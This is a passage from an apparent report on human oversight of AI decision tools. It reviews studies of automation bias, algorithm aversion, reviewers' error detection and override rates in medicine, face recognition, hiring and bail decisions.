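|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% | 3.3 |

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. If the diagnoses are yes-or-no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and the doctors override the tool whenever they disagree, then in 1,000 cases they would correct 80 of its 100 errors and spoil 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses. Accuracy would drop to 80 per cent, the same as the doctors achieve without the tool. Before overriding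 a more accurate tool, a doctor therefore needs some sign, beyond their own disagreement, that it is wrong in that particular case.

Those cases are also harder to catch because they are rare. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The table above assumes that the reviewer still catches half of the errors when only one output in a thousand is wrong, which is probably too optimistic.

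### The face recognition study

When a system is set to make fewer errors, those that remain may be the most convincing. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with four commercial face recognition algorithms of similar accuracy. These algorithms score the similarity of two photographs and declare a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the algorithm takes two different people for the same person, but the faces in those matches are more alike, at least to the algorithm.

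The researchers picked false matches from almost nine million comparisons and grouped them into three bands by how strict a setting they passed. Pairs in the least strict band passed a setting with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 but failed one of 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the strictest band passed at 1 in 100,000 but failed at 1 in a million. Each of 801 volunteers without training in face comparison judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each band and three genuine matches. They answered on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same, and did not see the algorithm's result.

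The volunteers caught about 91 per cent of false matches in the lowest band and 79 per cent in the strictest. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell false matches from genuine ones, was 1.81 in the lowest band, 1.70 in the middle one and 1.24 in the strictest. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that even untrained people can catch many of an algorithm's errors, but that strict settings make this harder. The share of false matches that the volunteers missed more than doubled, from 8.5 to 21 per cent, but at one point Edakoth and colleagues overstate the decline by writing that detection rates fell by more than half.

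Stricter settings still leave far fewer false matches after review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people, a setting of 1 in 1,000 yields 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would let through about 85. A setting of 1 in 100,000 yields 10, and they would let through about two.

Such a reviewer is most useful when the system is often wrong, and reduces errors overall only if enough of the matches are false to begin with. At the rates for the strictest band, roughly 30 per cent of the matches must be false for the reviewer to break even. The true threshold is probably lower, since the genuine pairs in the test were among the hardest. Most travellers at a passport gate carry their own passport, so most of the people a reviewer rejected there would be honest, which may be acceptable if it delays them only a few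 minutes. The Detroit police chief thought his department's system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 matches from such a system, a reviewer who performed like these volunteers would reject about 758 of the 960 false ones and 13 of the 40 genuine ones.

The algorithms also differed in how easy they were to oversee. In the strictest band, reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm to 1.44 for another, and the share of false matches they missed varied almost twofold. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for two systems of a different kind, which were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's. An agency that chooses between products by accuracy alone could therefore pick the one whose errors its staff are least able to detect.

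The face recognition figures call for some caution. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches per band, so a few unusual faces could account for much of the difference between algorithms. Nine of every twelve pairs were false, which may have made volunteers more willing to answer "different". The photographs were also better than those that police or border guards usually have. Real reviewers often know that the algorithm has reported a match, which can make them more likely to agree with it.

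### What raises sensitivity

Reviewers are probably helped most by information that the system lacks. A caseworker who rereads the same form as the system has little to add, but one who phones the claimant may learn that an employer reported the wrong income. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mathematically for people who do not realise how much their information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is severe, an AI that is more accurate than the person does best alone, but if it is moderate, a person assisted by a somewhat more accurate AI can still do better than that AI alone.

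In face recognition, people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites a study in which combining one trained examiner's judgments with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. The examiner and the algorithm judged independently in that study, which differs from asking a person to approve the algorithm's match.

Time matters too, though reviewers can use it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about focusing on areas where they knew the AI was weak. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches, so they do not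 show which would have caught more errors.

Expertise and confidence do not guarantee that a reviewer will catch a wrong output. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that professionals who compare faces commonly make errors in 10 to 20 per cent of cases even under ideal conditions, and do worse with poor images or under time pressure. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate, and experience reduced this loss but did not eliminate it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 36 people who oversaw an AI that writes software and felt confident while they missed hidden defects. They had run generic checks that faulty code could pass, when they needed tests that would fail if the code was wrong.

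Explanations can work the same way if they lead the reviewer to evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. With a tool that pointed them to the relevant passages, they were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They raised fewer false alarms without missing more problems, which suggests the tool helped them tell flawed requests from sound ones. However, they were checking court filings, not an AI's decisions.

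Other explanations only move the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review another AI's recommendations, with either no account of how it had reached them or accounts of varying length. The reviewing models caught nearly every error regardless, but some rejected more correct recommendations when the account was longer. The most affected model rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations with no account and 96 per cent with a detailed one. People might react differently, and longer accounts might even make them reject less. Still, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI tool's design can shift people's thresholds while their overall performance looks the same, and that expertise does not prevent this.

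An organisation can also change which cases reach the reviewer, without changing the reviewer's sensitivity. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes systems that produce a set of possible answers, guaranteed to include the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the system decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses. Suppose the system with 200 errors in 10,000 outputs could pick out 400 doubtful cases that contained 160 of the errors. The neutral reviewer with a d′ of 1, who did so much harm in the earlier example, would now catch about 111 errors and create about 74. That would leave 163 in total, including the 40 among the outputs nobody reviewed. This result depends entirely on how well the system identifies its doubtful cases.

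### When nobody knows the correct answer

Calculating *H* and *F* requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Organisations often don't know this, as *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) points out, because no record shows what the correct decision would have been. A welfare office that refuses an advance to an honest claimant may never find out that the claimant was honest. DWP's figures take its employees' decisions as correct, so they don't show which of those decisions were wrong.

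Expert opinion is a better standard, but experts disagree. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared an algorithm with seven specialists who looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Individual specialists detected between 12.5 and 100 per cent of the seizures that the majority of the group identified, and the algorithm detected 87.5 per cent. When the researchers left one specialist at a time out of the majority, the algorithm's score ranged from 75 to 100 per cent, although its outputs stayed the same. The full group's majority identified only eight cases, so a single disputed recording made a large difference.

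Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Even perfect records would not supply that standard. The recruitment software discussed earlier selected women at 75 per cent of the men's rate. A reviewer who overrides its shortlist has caught an error under the provider's 80 per cent rule, but may have made one under a standard that looks only at each applicant's qualifications. If so, the override would raise *H* in the first evaluation and *F* in the second. A reviewer who sees one application at a time could not apply the provider's rule, because the disparity appears only across the whole group.

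Laux and Ruschemeier add that the standard may change over time, which makes it even harder to show that automation bias affected a decision. They read the AI Act's documentation rules as suggesting that providers tell deployers how a system should perform. Reviewers will therefore probably look for unfairness as the provider defined it, unless the deployer chooses its own standard.

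## Why reviewers go along with wrong outputs

Reviewers sometimes approve an error they would have avoided if they had judged the case alone. The usual explanation is automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as when a caseworker refuses a claimant because of a fraud flag although the payslips in the file are plainly genuine. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a caseworker pays a claim with an obviously forged payslip because no flag appeared.

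Errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong output, can cause harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

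Psychologists first described automation bias in research on aviation. Autopilots had not eliminated crashes, partly because crews became complacent and followed imperfect automated guidance. In the 1990s Mosier and Skitka argued that people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Parasuraman and Manzey later explained both complacency and automation bias as effects of attention.

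### How the tendency develops

A reviewer has good reason to check a new system closely, but if it proves reliable, the checks begin to look like wasted effort. Suppose that each check takes five minutes and finds half of the errors. If one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds an error after 100 minutes of checking on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes almost 17 hours. For someone with other work to do, checking less is a fairly reasonable response. It becomes a problem if the system later gets worse, for example because employers adopt a new payslip format that it misreads, and the reviewer still checks as little as before.

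Workload and time pressure also make reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs, because they make it harder to spare the time and effort for each check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently. Junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do.

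An output can also influence how a reviewer reads the evidence. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues explain in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) that a recommendation can act as an anchor. The doctor starts from it and looks for signs that support it, so even a careful examination may end in agreement.

Reviewers may also go along with a wrong output because disagreeing exposes them to more blame. A caseworker who approves a wrong output can partly blame the system, but one who overrides a correct output is solely responsible for the mistake. Doctors may face a similar imbalance in court. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers have found these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who defers to the AI for this reason may have already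 noticed the error, so making them more attentive would not help.

### The heart sound experiment

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI system that had worked well starts to fail. Of their 48 participants, all of whom they describe as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors and 11 had more experience. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, saw two visual displays of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal with the system's help.

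The researchers told everyone that the AI had reached 96 per cent accuracy in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that they got worse over four blocks of ten recordings, half of them abnormal. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as another sign that something had broken.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
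|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above the AI's, below people unassisted |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above the AI's, below people unassisted |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58% |

The unassisted results come from half of the participants, who had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. Psychologists describe the requirement to answer first as a form of cognitive forcing because it makes people consider the evidence before they can rely on the AI.

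Participants who answered before seeing the AI's output showed no significant decline in the accuracy of their initial answers from beginning to end. Their final answers got worse, so some of them must have abandoned correct classifications because of the AI. This is stronger evidence of automation bias than a high rate of agreement would be, because someone who agrees with a wrong output may have been unable to judge the case, whereas these participants had already classified it correctly.

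Few people realised that the system was failing. In response to an open question after the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that its reliability had declined. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale after the AI had been wrong ten times in a row.

Yet the same participants overrode 58 per cent of the recommendations in the last block. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so their accuracy equals the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. They often rejected individual outputs without concluding that the system had broken down. Reviewers therefore need two rather different skills if an oversight rule requires them both to correct outputs and to spot malfunctions.

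Requiring participants to answer before seeing the recommendation did not provide the expected protection. In the last block, those who answered first got 52 per cent correct, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the requirement does harm.

A loss of confidence may explain why. Among participants who answered first, confidence in their initial answers had fallen by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. A doctor who thinks a heart sounds normal, and then sees a supposedly excellent AI label it "abnormal", may assume they misheard. Answering first could make this worse, because it makes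 every disagreement explicit. The researchers treat their explanation as tentative because they had not planned this part of the analysis.

Unlike in a clinic, participants had no patient to examine, no other test results and no competing tasks. Nearly half had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. The AI's decline was unusually fast and steady, and everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Schlicker and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched displays. However, the mismatch alone can hardly explain why participants abandoned their first answers, because they had heard and seen the same material when giving those answers.

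### Mammograms, exam forecasts and job applicants

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which found a larger effect among radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Each gap overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because part of it reflects help from the correct ones. Even so, the inexperienced radiologists rated about four in five mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong, which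 is hard to explain unless they were strongly inclined to agree with it.

Reviewers can also fail when they intervene constantly. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. For each pupil, participants received a short profile and a forecast from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the forecast unchanged, while others could adjust it. The researchers chose human and statistical forecasts that were nearly identical.

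Participants who could adjust the forecasts did so 63 per cent of the time, so they were not simply approving them. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 for people who could not make changes. They adjusted 64 per cent of the better forecasts but only 60 per cent of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and they changed those by less than the better ones. They were still more confident in their predictions than the people who could not intervene.

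Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That description seems right, but excessive trust is probably not the main reason they failed. The monitors saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used. If a pupil with a weak profile did brilliantly in the test, the monitors could not have told from those facts that the forecast was far too low. Better evidence of automation bias is that, when participants intervened, they changed the model's forecasts by about 10.5 percentiles and a person's by about 11.4. The difference is real but small, and the forecasts themselves were nearly identical.

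Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had added well or repaid more.

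A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

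The professionals followed both systems only loosely, and to the same degree. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the professionals still let some of the discrimination through, because even a small influence on each decision can produce discrimination if it always pushes in the same direction.

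Even a reviewer with a marked automation bias may do better with an AI than without one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study in radiography, participants became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after wrong feedback. On those figures, an AI would improve their accuracy overall if it was right more than about 26 per cent of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the threshold would be about 42 per cent. These figures do not show whether reviewers improve on the AI's own decisions.

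### When reviewers reject good advice

People tend to become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. As Sele and Chugunova recount, people who had not seen the algorithm err were indifferent or preferred it. In their own study, Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback, and those who had to accept the forecast unchanged chose the model over an equally accurate human 66 per cent of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust the forecasts. The right to overrule a system can therefore make people more willing to use it, even if they overrule it badly.

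The timing of the mistakes matters too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to rely too little on the algorithm in later decisions. The radiologists and the heart sound participants, by contrast, used systems that began well. Reviewers may distrust a product for a long time if it fails on its first day, but if it fails after a good year, they may go on trusting it more than they should.

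People rely more on a system when it is more accurate, but they don't adjust enough. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people depended more on automation as it became more reliable, yet fell further short of the best level of dependence. The heart sound experiment also found too little adjustment. In the first block, the AI was right nine times in ten, but participants relied on it too little. Their accuracy was 81 per cent, so they must have rejected between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct outputs, depending on how often they caught its one error. In the last block, after the AI had failed, the same participants relied on it too much, accepting 42 per cent of its outputs when they should have rejected them all.

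Reviewers may also accept advice that fits what they already think and reject advice that doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment, according to *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). This can be sensible, since agreement between two independent judgments is evidence that they are right. It becomes dangerous when the official's judgment rests on a stereotype, because a wrong output that fits the stereotype will then look right.

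Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. Their analysis gives this only limited support. Professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same extent whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or none, so neither AI seems to have reduced or increased the effect of their prejudices.

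Sometimes an output barely affects reviewers' decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one to ten for each applicant, and the researchers chose at random which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, yet applicants whose officers saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted.

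The officers read essays and recommendation letters that the models did not use, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. They therefore had other evidence and no default to overcome, unlike a radiologist who sees a suggested rating beside an image. Lee and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that officers treated the score as one input among many, but it would look much the same if they had ignored the score. The officers resisted arbitrary differences between the models, but this does not show whether they would have recognised a wrong score.

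### Trials of remedies

The simplest remedy is a warning, and the AI Act's duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias comes close to requiring one. Gaudeul and colleagues gave a fairly blunt one, telling professionals with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed these professionals how much weight the AI gave each characteristic. The professionals followed the generic AI just as much as others followed the fair AI. Because everyone with the generic AI received the warning, the experiment cannot rule out that they would have followed the AI even more without it.

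Training has not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with doctors who could choose whether to use a language model. The details here come from the medical newsletter AI-Rx. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how such models work, how to spot their errors and how to keep an independent judgment. Each doctor then diagnosed six cases. Half the doctors received correct suggestions from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and the doctors still gave the wrong suggestions too much weight.

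AI-Rx concludes that the solution is better system design, not better education. The trial doesn't fully support that conclusion, because all the doctors in it had the training. It shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to wrong outputs, but untrained doctors might have done worse.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in a series of criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong support affected their judgments, particularly when it came first. This suggests that answering first can help, but the heart sound experiment found no benefit.

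The two results may not conflict. A first answer protects reviewers only if they are prepared to stand by it, and the heart sound participants were losing confidence in theirs. They rated their skill in listening to hearts at only 3 out of 5 on average and believed the AI was nearly always right. Requiring a first answer might work better for people who are surer of their judgment. It takes more time, but Schlicker and colleagues think it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

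Explanations have done no better at protecting people from wrong outputs and, as Green pointed out, can even increase trust in those outputs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was misleading, their second attempt was often no better than their first, or even worse, and seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with odds ratios that could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6 to more than 5,000. An unchanged diagnosis also doesn't necessarily mean that the model misled the doctor, who may have had nothing better to offer. The trial gives no reason to expect explanations to protect reviewers from wrong outputs, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the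 wrong answers did.

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and clearer guidance on when to override. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether feedback corrects misplaced trust in two online experiments with 223 doctors. Khusainov (2026) describes the experiments for the Russian medical news site Medical Insider. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted patients into those likely to respond well and those likely to respond less well, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

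They could therefore have worked out that the AI's classification was wrong, but many kept following it. In one of the experiments, they did not even recognise that the drug had no effect. Some patients recover without treatment, so one recovery proves little, and a doctor has to compare many cases to see the pattern. A caseworker who occasionally hears that a refused claimant won an appeal is in a similar position but has even less information.

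Holding reviewers accountable has had somewhat more encouraging results. In a laboratory study from 2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. But it matters what people have to answer for. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. If an employer requires reviewers to explain every override but not their agreement, accountability will encourage them to agree.

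None of these trials shows whether a remedy would still work after a year of daily use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience with the algorithm. Over that time, automation bias may grow, people may learn when to trust the system, or they may start ignoring its alerts because there are too many.

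Schlicker and colleagues propose relieving the individual doctor of part of the task. Hospitals and developers see many more cases and could use monitoring tools to detect a malfunction, for instance by tracking shifts in how common a diagnosis is. That measure would have failed in their own experiment. The AI called six, seven, six and then five of the ten recordings in each block abnormal. In the last block it got every recording wrong, but five were in fact abnormal, so its total was correct. Counting the participants' overrides would have been more informative. They overrode at most 29 per cent of the AI's recommendations in the first block and 58 per cent in the last, so the rate at least doubled, even though most of those who overrode the AI had not noticed that anything was wrong.

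## What reviewers do in real cases

Any organisation that logs its reviewers' decisions can calculate their override rate, the share of outputs that they override. The rate counts good and bad overrides alike, so it doesn't prove whether reviewers are rubber-stamping outputs or judging them independently. In one American court, the few judges who outperformed an algorithm overrode it about as often as the many who did worse.

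### What an override rate can show

If *p* is the system's error rate, *H* the detection rate and *F* the false override rate, the override rate is

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The term *pH* is the share of outputs that are wrong and overridden by the reviewer, and (1 − *p*)*F* is the share that are correct and overridden. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and 5 per cent of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors and overrides 1 per cent of the correct outputs will override about 4 per cent of all cases, roughly the same as a careless reviewer who overrides 4 per cent at random.

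| Reviewer | Overrides in 10,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Careful | 395 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| Careless | 400 | 20 | 380 | 860 |

If the organisation knows how often the system is wrong, the override rate does set some limits on what review can have achieved. This system is wrong on 5 per cent of outputs, so a reviewer who overrides only 0.5 per cent cannot have caught more than a tenth of the errors. A reviewer who overrides 12 per cent must have made things worse, because they corrected at most 5 per cent of the outputs and changed at least 7 per cent that were right. In general, if all errors count equally, review has made things worse whenever the override rate is more than twice the error rate.

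Between these extremes, the override rate may depend on things that have little to do with the system's mistakes. In the Polish job centres, some managers forbade advisers to change the algorithm's category, so those advisers could have seen many errors and still recorded few overrides. Ethnographic research summarised by Lee and colleagues found that staff at a large urban police department and a criminal court often resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools did come into regular use, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation, and an override log would not record it.

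Scarcity also affects how often people override a rule. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They inferred the caseworkers' usual rule from past placements. When people moved out of one type of housing, caseworkers overrode this rule more often to place households there. Override rates also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. No AI system made recommendations in these cases, but a caseworker who overrides an algorithm would face the same shortage of housing.

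In their mathematical model, a caseworker might let a justified override go because overrides are limited. Suppose two decisions remain and the caseworker can make only one more override. Overriding in the last case has a 50% chance of gaining 8 units and otherwise gains nothing, so saving the override is worth 4 units on average. The caseworker should therefore pass up a gain of 3 now, even though they correctly see that the usual rule gives the wrong result.

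### A randomised trial with one judge

American courts provide some of the best field data, because many judges see a risk score before they decide whether an arrested person can go free until trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which needs no deposit.

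The researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the recommendation. They knew the recommendation in every case, so they could also check how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge hadn't seen it. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
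| Share of cash bail recommendations where the judge chose a signature bond | 57% | 48% |
| Share of signature bond recommendations where the judge chose cash bail | 15% | 11% |

The judge agreed with the tool in three cases out of four, but this doesn't show that the judge usually followed it, because most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in courts, reports that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. According to the trial's own counts, that is the rate at which the judge matched the recommendation without seeing it.

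Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the judge's decisions with and without the tool's recommendations. Random assignment allowed them to estimate this difference, but not either rate on its own, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. For the tool alone they could calculate only upper and lower bounds, but these suggest that following it in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. In particular, it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

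The judge's overrides therefore seem to have improved on the tool. Much of the improvement may be due to the tool's severity. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. A less severe formula might have achieved some of this improvement without a reviewer. As Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, the trial also evaluated only one judge, so it cannot show how much judges differ.

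### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a larger group of judges and separated their skill from their severity. The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

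The researchers compared the outcomes of each judge's decisions with what they estimated would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Some of the people it would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the behaviour of the people those judges released indicates how the whole low-scoring group would have behaved. Where no judge had released the entire group, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated the calculation for other score thresholds.

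An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was on average 2.4 percentage points more common among the defendants they released than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90-10 split in the version published by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

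The judges erred more in whom they released than in how many. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent, which implies that the defendants they jailed were on average less risky than those they released. The comparison is uncertain because the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total number of incidents, from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants.

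How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict how well the judge did. In an earlier study of hiring cited by Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, the managers who made the most overrides made worse hires. The better and worse judges also overrode the algorithm for similar kinds of defendant, as far as the algorithm's data could show. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

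In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the ability to pay bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. Unrelated cases also affected them. For instance, a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that their release rate fell by up to 12 percentage points after a different defendant allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges showed no such drop.

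The judges may have been pursuing other aims, although the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results barely changed when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its social cost. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably, but a judge's results in the first half of the data predicted those in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges are unlikely to be due to luck alone.

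Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find in their review that risk scores have changed judges' decisions only modestly, that judges often override them, and that judges in Virginia used them less over time. They think this should ease fears of automation bias. It may well do so for courts, but the judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain and still mostly did worse than the algorithm.

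The tools in these studies were also fairly weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that measured how often six pretrial tools gave a higher risk score to a person who went on to commit misconduct than to one who did not. The results ranged from 64 to 73 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A judge could reasonably hope to improve on such a tool.

### Child welfare workers and faulty scores

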